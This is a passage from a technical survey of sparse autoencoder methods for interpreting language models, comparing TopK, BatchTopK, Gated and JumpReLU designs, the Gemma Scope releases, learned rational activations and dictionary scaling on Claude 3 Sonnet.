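The paper's results suggest that some tokens take more latents to reconstruct than others. Tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present once the model has read more text. The first token was by far the easiest. The two most frequently active latents in GPT-2 Small, which track position in the passage, also seemed to be cut off at low values, probably because other latents displaced them from the k largest.

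Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the average at $k$ but let the number vary. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK puts all the pre-activations in one list and keeps the $nk$ largest. With two tokens and $k = 2$, it keeps the four largest of these eight numbers:

| Token | Pre-activations | $z$ with TopK | $z$ with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0.3,\ -1.0)$ | $(3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(3.0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
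| B | $(2.0,\ 1.8,\ 1.5,\ 0.1)$ | $(2.0,\ 1.8,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(2.0,\ 1.8,\ 1.5,\ 0)$ |

BatchTopK moves a place from token A, where it was filled by interference, to token B, where it holds a strong third latent. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between the two methods in terms of their constraints. TopK constrains each token separately, so an extra latent can help a lot on one token and not at all on another, whereas BatchTopK applies a single constraint to the whole batch.

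This creates a problem after training, because a token's code would depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average each batch's smallest surviving activation over a number of batches to get a threshold $\theta$. From then on, a latent is active if its pre-activation exceeds $\theta$. In the example, the smallest surviving activation is 1.5.

The comparison used autoencoders trained on a billion tokens each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with $k$ set to 16, 32 or 64. On both models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and degraded the language model's predictions less. With BatchTopK, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the start-of-text marker, where the model has nothing to represent yet. The comparison did not test whether the latents were easier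 or harder to interpret.

Measurements by Balagansky and colleagues suggest that using the same number of latents for every token does little harm. They trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B to use an average of 64 latents per token. With a fixed threshold, which lets the number vary, it explained only 0.13 percentage points more variance than with exactly 64 latents per token. For an autoencoder trained with TopK, switching to a threshold lowered the explained variance from 0.858 to 0.851. On this evidence, which comes from one model and one value of $k$, most of the benefit of BatchTopK comes from its effect on training.

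### Latents near the cutoff

Another weakness of selection by rank is that a latent can become inactive because another latent's pre-activation rises slightly, even if its own stays the same. With the pre-activations $(3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0.3,\ -1.0)$ and $k = 2$, the second latent is active, but it becomes inactive if the third pre-activation rises to 0.5.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters by paraphrasing texts. They defined a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, and separately examined rare latents, those active on 0.5 to 5% of activation vectors.

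| $k$ | Average sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 |
| 64 | 0.591 |
| 128 | 0.497 |

Dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so choosing an autoencoder by its error alone would have meant choosing one with the least reliable rare latents. These latents seem to be less reliable at higher $k$ because activations crowd together near the cutoff. The $k$th and $(k+1)$th largest latents differed by less than 0.01 on 54% of inputs with $k = 128$, compared with 10% with $k = 32$. When the input was paraphrased, the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

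Besides rank, the ReLU that follows the selection could cause these dropouts, because the lowest selected pre-activation was often negative with larger $k$. Gao and colleagues had found that this ReLU made no visible difference, since the $k$ largest values were almost always positive for reasonable $k$. Their dictionaries were mostly much wider, which leaves more positive values to choose from.

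Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on a paraphrase of the text. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by almost 9 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction. Their autoencoders were small and were trained on only 10 million tokens. Also, a latent for a particular word should turn off when a paraphrase removes that word. They did not test BatchTopK. Its fixed threshold would stop one latent from displacing another, but a latent just above the threshold could still fall below it.

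### Use in 2025 and 2026

TopK and BatchTopK have become standard choices, including in studies that are not about autoencoder design. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) applies TopK, with OpenAI's initialisation, to a model learning two languages. Llama Scope, the public collection that supplied Chen and colleagues' Llama autoencoders, uses TopK with 131,072 latents and $k = 50$. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, trained TopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They lowered $k$ from 200 to 20 early in training, much as Makhzani and Frey had done with images of digits.

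BatchTopK has a similar range of uses. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses it, with 3,000 latents and an average of 50 active, to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which gives latents different timescales, trains all its autoencoders with BatchTopK and switches them to a fixed threshold after training.

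## Gemma 2: a learned threshold for each latent

TopK selects the active latents by comparing them with one another. Google DeepMind's Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, both from 2024, compare each latent with its own threshold. Both designs separate determining whether a latent is active from estimating how active it is. Google DeepMind tested JumpReLU on Gemma 2, its family of open language models, and then used it for a large public collection of autoencoders.

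### A gate and a magnitude

In a ReLU autoencoder, one number does both jobs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the L1 penalty helps with the first job, because it keeps most latents off, but distorts the second. Their encoder therefore has two paths:

$$\pi^{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \pi^{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{mag}},$$

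$$z_i = H(\pi^{\text{gate}}_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{mag}}_i).$$

$H$ is the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The gate path switches latent $i$ on or off, and the magnitude path supplies its value if it is on.

A second full encoder matrix would increase the autoencoder's size by half. Instead, each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by a learned positive number $\rho_i$. For each latent, both paths then use the same direction and differ only in scale and bias. Tying the matrices this way adds only two numbers per latent, and it worked slightly better than two independent matrices in the team's tests.

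With shared rows, the two paths collapse into one. Let $u$ be the dot product of the gate row with $x - b_{\text{pre}}$. The gate is open when $u + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$. Multiplying by $\rho$ and adding $b_{\text{mag}}$ to both sides gives

$$\rho u + b_{\text{mag}} \;>\; b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}} .$$

The left side is the magnitude pre-activation, and the right side is a constant, which we can call $\theta$. So the latent is on exactly when its magnitude pre-activation exceeds $\theta$. For positive $\theta$ the ReLU no longer does anything, and the encoder is an ordinary linear map followed by

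$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta),$$

where $z$ stands for the pre-activation. The function is zero up to $\theta$, jumps to $\theta$ there, and then returns its input unchanged.

Here are the two tokens from the BatchTopK example again, with $\theta = 0.5$ for every latent:

| Encoder | Token A: $(3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0.3,\ -1.0)$ | Token B: $(2.0,\ 1.8,\ 1.5,\ 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias $-0.5$ | $(2.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(1.5,\ 1.3,\ 1.0,\ 0)$ |
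| TopK, $k = 2$ | $(3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(2.0,\ 1.8,\ 0,\ 0)$ |
| JumpReLU, $\theta = 0.5$ | $(3.0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(2.0,\ 1.8,\ 1.5,\ 0)$ |

The biased ReLU and JumpReLU turn on the same latents, but the ReLU subtracts 0.5 from each of their values. JumpReLU uses one latent for token A and three for token B, without using the rest of the batch.

A threshold filters readings only by their size, so one set between 0.4 and 0.6 would remove a real feature of strength 0.4 and keep interference of 0.6. In the earlier example of two overlapping directions, a false reading reached 1.2. A threshold high enough to remove it would also remove the first latent's own feature at strength 1, so the encoder directions still have to tilt away from their neighbours.

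The Gated paper includes a toy example in which no threshold perfectly separates readings where a feature is present from those where it is absent. The readings follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and one around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A threshold of 1 keeps about 98% of the readings where the feature is present and about 16% of those where it is absent. A ReLU that starts at 1 keeps the same readings but distorts their strengths by subtracting 1 from each.

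### Training the gate

The step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so the reconstruction error sends no gradient back to the gate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got around this by giving the gate path a task of its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}}_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{gate}}$ is the decoder's reconstruction from $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}})$. The gate path is in effect trained as an ordinary L1 autoencoder, so its values shrink, but the actual output uses only its on/off decisions. The third term treats the decoder as fixed, so the shrunken values cannot influence the dictionary. Letting the decoder learn from that term too made results worse.

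The extra reconstruction makes a training step cost 50% more compute. For a fair comparison, the team gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents. One pair of results, from the residual stream of Gemma-7B after layer 20, shows the typical pattern:

| Autoencoder | Latents | Average L0 | Loss recovered | Relative bias $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 196,608 | 10.4 | 91.9% | 0.77 |
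| Gated | 131,072 | 10.0 | 96.7% | 1.00 |

The last column measures shrinkage. Multiplying all reconstructions by $1/\gamma$ would minimise the squared error, so the ReLU reconstructions should be about 29% longer, while the Gated ones are the right length. At many of the sites tested, Gated autoencoders needed half as many active latents as ReLU autoencoders to recover the same share of the loss.

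Removing shrinkage accounted for little of the Gated autoencoder's gain. In a one-layer model, the team froze a trained ReLU autoencoder's directions and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the two autoencoders, so the Gated one must also have learned better directions. Gao and colleagues had found similar evidence when they tested TopK.

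### A gradient for the threshold

If a Gated encoder is a linear map with a JumpReLU, one could also drop the gate and train the threshold directly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, did this with the loss that earlier work had avoided:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 ,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is L0. Each active latent now costs a flat fee of $\lambda$, however strong it is. For an isolated feature of strength $a$, keeping the latent at its correct value costs $\lambda$ and switching it off costs $a^2$. The best choice is to keep the full value when $a^2 > \lambda$ and otherwise to use zero. With $\lambda = 0.25$, this is a JumpReLU with $\theta = 0.5$. The L1 penalty would have subtracted $\lambda/2$ from every active latent.

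Neither term of this loss provides a gradient that training can use to adjust $\theta$. Suppose a latent's pre-activation on some input is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 leaves the loss unchanged because the latent stays off. Lowering it past 0.4 switches the latent on, and the loss jumps. On any single input, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is therefore zero except at the jump, where it does not exist.

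The average loss over all inputs behaves differently. As $\theta$ moves, it passes the pre-activations of more and more inputs, and the average changes smoothly. *Jumping Ahead* derives its gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

| Term | Meaning |
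|---|---|
| $\pi_i$ | the pre-activation of latent $i$, which varies from input to input |
| $\theta_i$ | the threshold of latent $i$ |
| $p_i(\theta_i)$ | the probability density of $\pi_i$ at the threshold, that is, how crowded the pre-activations are there |
| $I_i$ | the increase in squared error from switching latent $i$ off when its pre-activation is exactly at the threshold |
| $\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i]$ | the average of $I_i$ over the inputs that lie at the threshold |
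| $\lambda$ | the penalty saved by switching one latent off |

Raising the threshold by a tiny amount $\delta$ switches the latent off on a fraction $p_i(\theta_i)\,\delta$ of inputs. On each of these inputs, the squared error changes by $I_i$ and the penalty falls by $\lambda$. Multiplying the fraction by the net change, $I_i - \lambda$, gives the formula.

The formula for $I_i$ treats an input exactly at the threshold as half on, so $\hat{x}$ contains half of the latent's contribution. Suppose that $\theta = 0.5$ and everything else in the input is reconstructed perfectly. If the feature is present at strength 0.5, the remaining error is $0.25\,d_i$, and $I_i = 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.25$, which is the squared error of leaving the feature out. If the reading is pure interference, the remaining error is $-0.25\,d_i$ and $I_i = -0.25$, because switching the latent off would remove an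 error.

Now suppose that 80% of the readings at the threshold are genuine and 20% are false. The average of $I_i$ is $0.8 \times 0.25 - 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.15$. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and a density of 0.2, the gradient is $(0.15 - 0.25) \times 0.2 = -0.02$. Because the gradient is negative, raising the threshold lowers the expected loss, so training raises the threshold. With no false readings, the gradient would be zero and the threshold would stay at 0.5. Interference therefore raises the threshold until a borderline latent improves the reconstruction, on average, by just enough to offset its sparsity penalty.

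### The window around the threshold

Training cannot use the exact formula, because almost no input in a batch lands precisely on the threshold. Instead it uses the inputs that land close to it. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} \big(I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $K$ is 1 between $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 0 elsewhere. Only inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold count. This is kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a density from a sample, and $\varepsilon$ is its bandwidth.

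If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the same example, the window runs from 0.45 to 0.55. If 20 of 1,000 inputs fall inside it, the estimated density is $20/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.2$. Suppose 16 of these readings are genuine, with an average $I_i$ of 0.25, and four are false, with an average of $-0.25$. The sum is then $16 \times 0 + 4 \times (-0.5) = -2$, and dividing by $N\varepsilon = 100$ gives $-0.02$, as before.

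A straight-through estimator puts this into practice. In the forward pass, the autoencoder uses the real step. In the backward pass, where the software computes gradients, it replaces the step's useless derivative with an invented one:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} H(\pi - \theta) \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{\pi - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \mathrm{JumpReLU}(\pi) \;\to\; -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{\pi - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

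This treats the vertical jump as a steep ramp of width $\varepsilon$. Straight-through estimators are an old technique, often justified only by the fact that they work in practice. Here, however, the chain rule turns the two invented derivatives into exactly the sum above, so averaging over the batch gives a proper estimate of the true gradient.

The value of $\varepsilon$ matters more than the shape of $K$; a triangle or a bell curve worked about as well as the rectangle. According to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a window that is too wide gives steady but biased estimates, and the autoencoder ends up sparse but reconstructs less accurately than it could have. A window that is too narrow gives estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train, and the autoencoder does not become sparse. The team settled on $\varepsilon = 0.001$, after scaling the activation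 vectors so that their average squared length was 1.

The L0 penalty updates only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights learn from the reconstruction error alone, as they do with TopK. Lead author Rajamanoharan wrote in an online comment that using pseudo-derivatives for the other weights had worked less well, and that replacing L0 with L1 in this setup had also worsened the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

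### JumpReLU, Gated and TopK on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the three designs on Gemma 2 9B. They trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens each, using the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31. For each design, they trained several autoencoders with different numbers of active latents. Their main measure was the increase in Gemma's loss when the reconstruction replaced the original vector.

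At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently beat Gated and was at least as good as TopK, often slightly better. It also takes slightly less compute to train than either, because it needs neither Gated's second reconstruction nor TopK's sorting. The team called it "a mild improvement".

People found the latents of all three designs about equally easy to interpret. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 autoencoders, without knowing the design, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether the latent mostly had a single meaning. Their answers were distributed similarly for all three designs, but with 135 ratings per design, the study could have missed a modest difference.

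In an automated test of 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders, Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The differences between designs were again small compared with the spread within each. An untrained JumpReLU autoencoder with random weights scored much lower, though clearly above zero. The test was lenient because Gemini predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, though it was not shown the true values again.

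Gao and colleagues found that TopK harmed GPT-2's predictions less than any other design they tried. This does not directly contradict the results here, because their paper came out a month before *Jumping Ahead* and they did not test a JumpReLU trained with an L0 penalty. Both groups agree that choosing latents separately from estimating their strengths works better than a ReLU with an L1 penalty. They still disagree about whether a ranking or a threshold is better, but the difference is small, and each group measured it on its own models while introducing its own method.

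Later figures from outside both companies suggest that the difference can go either way. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, report measurements of public autoencoders with 4,096 latents for Pythia-160m:

| Design | Average L0 | Squared error (× 100) | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 0.125 |

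TopK has the lower squared error, though it uses slightly more active latents, and JumpReLU does less harm to the model's predictions. The choice between them can reasonably depend on other things, such as whether the number of active latents should vary between tokens.

### Very frequent latents

JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders have some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, a flaw that Gated autoencoders mostly avoid. Such frequent activity is odd for a method meant to find rare features. In *Jumping Ahead*, these latents tended to be harder to interpret, although less so in sparser autoencoders. JumpReLU had no more of them than TopK. When the cutoff was lowered to 1% of tokens, Gated autoencoders had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU, and sometimes considerably more.

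Fewer than 0.06% of the latents in any of these dictionaries were active on over 10% of tokens, or at most 78 out of 131,072. If a dictionary had all 78, they would supply at least 7.8 active latents per token on average, and all the autoencoders in this comparison had an L0 below 100. Someone reading through the active latents for individual tokens would therefore see them often. When Lieberum and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 524,288, most latents became rarer, but a cluster of very frequent ones remained.

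The L0 penalty may be part of the reason some latents activate very frequently, since it is the same for a strong activation as for a weak one. Rajamanoharan guessed that an L1 penalty would remove these latents but had not checked.

A more direct remedy is to penalise how often each latent is active. This frequency is the average of the latent's step function over a batch, so the straight-through estimator can supply a gradient for any penalty on it. When McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) added a strong penalty of this kind in *Gemma Scope 2*, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens.

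It is less clear whether one should remove the very frequent latents. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that a model may contain properties that are present most of the time, perhaps spread over several dimensions. Forcing the autoencoder to split these properties into rarer pieces could then raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from what the model represents. The two most frequent latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small give this objection some support, because they track the position in the passage, which every token has. *Jumping Ahead* raises a separate concern that JumpReLU might reconstruct no better than Gated without the very frequent latents.

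### Gemma Scope

Training autoencoders for every part of a modern language model is too expensive for most researchers. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024 so that others could use autoencoders it had already trained. All of these autoencoders use JumpReLU.

| Gemma 2 model | Where | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | all 26 layers, three sites each | 16,384 and 65,536 |
| 9B | all 42 layers, three sites each | 16,384 and 131,072 |
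| 2B and 9B | residual stream, three layers each | about 1 million |
| 27B | residual stream, three layers | 131,072 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | residual stream, three layers | 16,384 and 131,072 |

The first two rows alone contain 408 combinations of layer, site and size. Each combination has several autoencoders with different L0, which brings the total to over 2,000. A further series varies only the number of latents at one middle layer of the 2B and 9B models, for studying the effect of dictionary size.

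Each autoencoder was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The project used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute and about 20 pebibytes of disk space (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). For a single site and layer of the 9B model, 8 billion vectors of 3,584 numbers fill about 100 tebibytes. Storing the vectors was still much cheaper than running Gemma again for every new autoencoder.

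In the evaluations, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harms the model's predictions more than replacing an MLP or attention output, even though the share of variance explained is similar. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because all information from earlier layers reaches later ones through the residual stream, whereas one MLP or attention output is only a small addition to it. The autoencoders did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, probably because the training text was mostly English.

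Most of the autoencoders were trained on the base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. On text written by the instruction-tuned 9B model, these autoencoders raised that model's loss only slightly more than autoencoders trained on it did. Their reconstruction errors compared less favourably. The team tentatively suggests that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

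### The collection for Gemma 3

The successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions. Every layer has autoencoders at the same three sites, with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents and a low or a high L0. Four layers of each model have a wider range of autoencoders, including residual-stream dictionaries with about a million latents.

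The activation function is still JumpReLU, but the training has changed in several ways. Gemma Scope users had to take whatever L0 a given $\lambda$ produced. McDougall and colleagues instead set a target $L^\star$ in advance and used the penalty

$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L^\star}\, \big(\lVert z \rVert_0 - L^\star\big)^2 ,$$

which is zero at the target and grows on both sides of it. This gives JumpReLU one of the conveniences of TopK. The new autoencoders also have the frequency penalty and nested Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of a dictionary work as a smaller dictionary by itself. For the instruction-tuned models, the team started from the base-model autoencoders and trained them further on responses that the chat models had written.

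Much of the release goes beyond strict autoencoders. Transcoders have the same encoder and decoder but predict an MLP's output from its input, so their latents represent what the layer computes. Crosscoders reconstruct four layers at once to capture features spread over several layers. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends transcoders for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. It recommends residual-stream autoencoders with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for finding or steering a particular behaviour.

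By then the team had cut back its basic research on autoencoders. It did so after Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. A linear probe is a single direction trained on labelled examples for one task. The team presents the new collection mainly as a tool for others.

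### Learning the shape of the activation function

ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all have a shape that a person chose. Yin and colleagues let training choose it. Their activation function is a ratio of two polynomials, followed by a ReLU:

$$z_i = C_{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{P(\pi_i / C_{\text{in}})}{Q(\pi_i / C_{\text{in}})}\right).$$

$P$ has degree 9 and $Q$ has degree 8. By construction, $Q$ never falls below 1, which rules out division by zero. All latents share the 18 coefficients and the two scales $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$, so the whole autoencoder gains only 20 trainable parameters. Ratios of polynomials suit this purpose because they can approximate sharp corners and jumps well.

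A single function shared by all latents can still replace a JumpReLU with a different threshold for each latent. Dividing a latent's pre-activation by its threshold and subtracting 1 gives $v = \pi_i/\theta_i - 1$, which is positive exactly when the latent is on. The shared function returns $v + 1$ for positive $v$ and zero otherwise. Multiplying the latent's decoder column by $\theta_i$ restores the original scale.

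The method starts from a trained autoencoder. It copies the weights, fits the 20 numbers so that the new activation function approximates the old one, and then trains everything together while holding L0 at its original value. This last step takes at most about 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card, though the procedure may repeat it up to three times to match the original L0.

| Model | Original design | Average L0 | Squared error before | After |
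|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | ReLU | 501 | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| Pythia-160m | JumpReLU | 314 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-160m | TopK | 640 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 1,272 | 0.743 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 712 | 0.468 | 0.464 |
| Gemma 2 2B | TopK | 640 | 0.793 | 0.754 |

Only the before and after figures within each row are comparable, because the two models' errors are on different scales and the dictionaries differ in size. ReLU autoencoders improved a lot, and the others improved slightly. For the GPT-2 Small ReLU autoencoder, which had an L0 of 51, the error fell by only 3%, but the harm to the model's predictions fell by 29%.

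Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure with the activation function frozen to measure how much of the improvement came from the extra training. For a ReLU autoencoder on Pythia-160m with an L0 of about 122, the error fell from 2.60 to 2.54 with a frozen ReLU and to 1.69 with a trainable function, so 93% of the improvement came from the function's new shape. For a JumpReLU autoencoder, the error fell from 1.34 to 1.33 with a frozen function and to 1.31 with a trainable one, so changing the shape helped little.

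Starting from a plain ReLU, the function developed a smooth but steep jump near zero during training, close to the one that JumpReLU has by design. This change closed around 80% of the gap in error between ReLU and TopK autoencoders at L0 values of about 40 and 80. The shape is more informative than the size of the gain because training could have produced another kind of curve, yet the function moved towards the same separation as JumpReLU between whether a latent is active and how strongly.

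The largest gains occur with hundreds of active latents per token, many more than the 30 to 60 that Google DeepMind recommends for most uses of its Gemma 3 autoencoders. The tests covered autoencoders with at most 65,536 latents and models with at most 2 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues checked the meaning of the latents only by training simple classifiers on them. The classifiers were as accurate as before, at 93.7% on Pythia-160m for both the ReLU autoencoder and its replacement.

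## Claude 3 Sonnet and two embedding models: how dictionary size changes the directions found

The comparisons of ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU mostly kept the number of latents fixed. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team varied it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They took the activation vectors from the residual stream halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract features.

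### A penalty weighted by decoder length

These autoencoders use ReLU and the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2 .$$

The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening columns, so the columns no longer need to have length 1.

Any autoencoder with columns of other lengths has an exact equivalent with unit columns. For a positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cu) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, so we can multiply a latent's encoder row $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ by the length of its column and divide the column by the same number:

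$$w_i' = \lVert d_i \rVert\, w_i, \qquad b_i' = \lVert d_i \rVert\, b_i, \qquad d_i' = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert} .$$

The reconstruction and the penalty stay the same on every input. Anthropic's team makes this conversion after training, which simplifies the analysis.

The new penalty still causes shrinkage. By the earlier formula, an isolated feature loses $\lambda/2$ of its strength, or 2.5 at the $\lambda = 5$ used here, and the penalty removes any isolated feature weaker than that. The team scales the activation vectors so that their average squared length is $d$. Anthropic has not published $d$ for Claude 3 Sonnet, but in a model with $d = 4{,}096$ a typical vector would have length 64. A later Anthropic recipe by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues gives each latent its own learned threshold, using techniques from Google DeepMind's JumpReLU work.

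### Three dictionaries for one layer

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token in each of the three dictionaries, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The dictionaries differed much more in how many of their latents were dead:

| Latents | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

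The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. The team counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, so some dead latents may just activate very rarely. But the training method probably explains most of them. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4 activations with an auxiliary loss for dead latents, and only 7% of its latents were dead.

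Many of the living latents respond to specific concepts. One in the largest dictionary is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in text and also on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had a latent by giving Claude phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest missed some. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them.

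Whether a concept has its own latent depends largely on how often it occurs. The team checked whether 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) had their own latents, and counted how often each name appears in text similar to the training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the team multiplied the frequencies by the number of living latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

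By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The frequencies are rough because a search for "lead" also finds the verb. The autoencoders' training data also closely resembled Claude's, so the result does not show whether a concept's frequency matters in Claude's training data or in the autoencoders'. A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for large non-capital cities and for New York State would together identify New York City.

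### What a wide dictionary costs

Bricken and colleagues had estimated in 2023 how large a wide autoencoder would be, using an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and an expansion factor of 100. This gives a million latents, so the encoder matrix has $1{,}000{,}000 \times 10{,}000$ entries, or 10 billion, and the decoder matrix has the same number. The biases add only about a million, so the total is about 20 billion parameters for one site in one layer. At four bytes each, the parameters take up 80 gigabytes, and the two running averages that Adam keeps for every parameter bring the total to 240 gigabytes.

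A larger autoencoder also needs more training data. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. If each latent's concept must appear in the training data a fixed number of times, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents, and compute must grow with the square of that number. Going from 12 million living latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and on GPT-4 the number of tokens needed for the reconstruction error to stop improving grew more slowly than the dictionary.

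The activation vectors have to be in random order for training, and Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes how the team outgrew its first method for shuffling them. In that method, each of many jobs read the whole dataset and wrote out its own share, which took days once the dataset reached 100 terabytes. The new method splits the data into random piles, keeps splitting any pile that is too big for one machine's memory, and then shuffles each pile.

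Most public collections instead consist of many smaller dictionaries. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one such collection on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. The "millions" in the title appears to be the total number of latents across dictionaries. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. With three sites in each of 28 layers, the larger size gives about 5.5 million. The number of different features is probably much lower, because information stays in the residual stream from layer to layer and can have a latent at each layer.

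The larger dictionaries were not always better. For attention outputs at the same L0, the 65,000-latent dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than the 16,000-latent ones. He and colleagues suggest that the additional latents split stable features into less consistent pieces.

### Feature splitting

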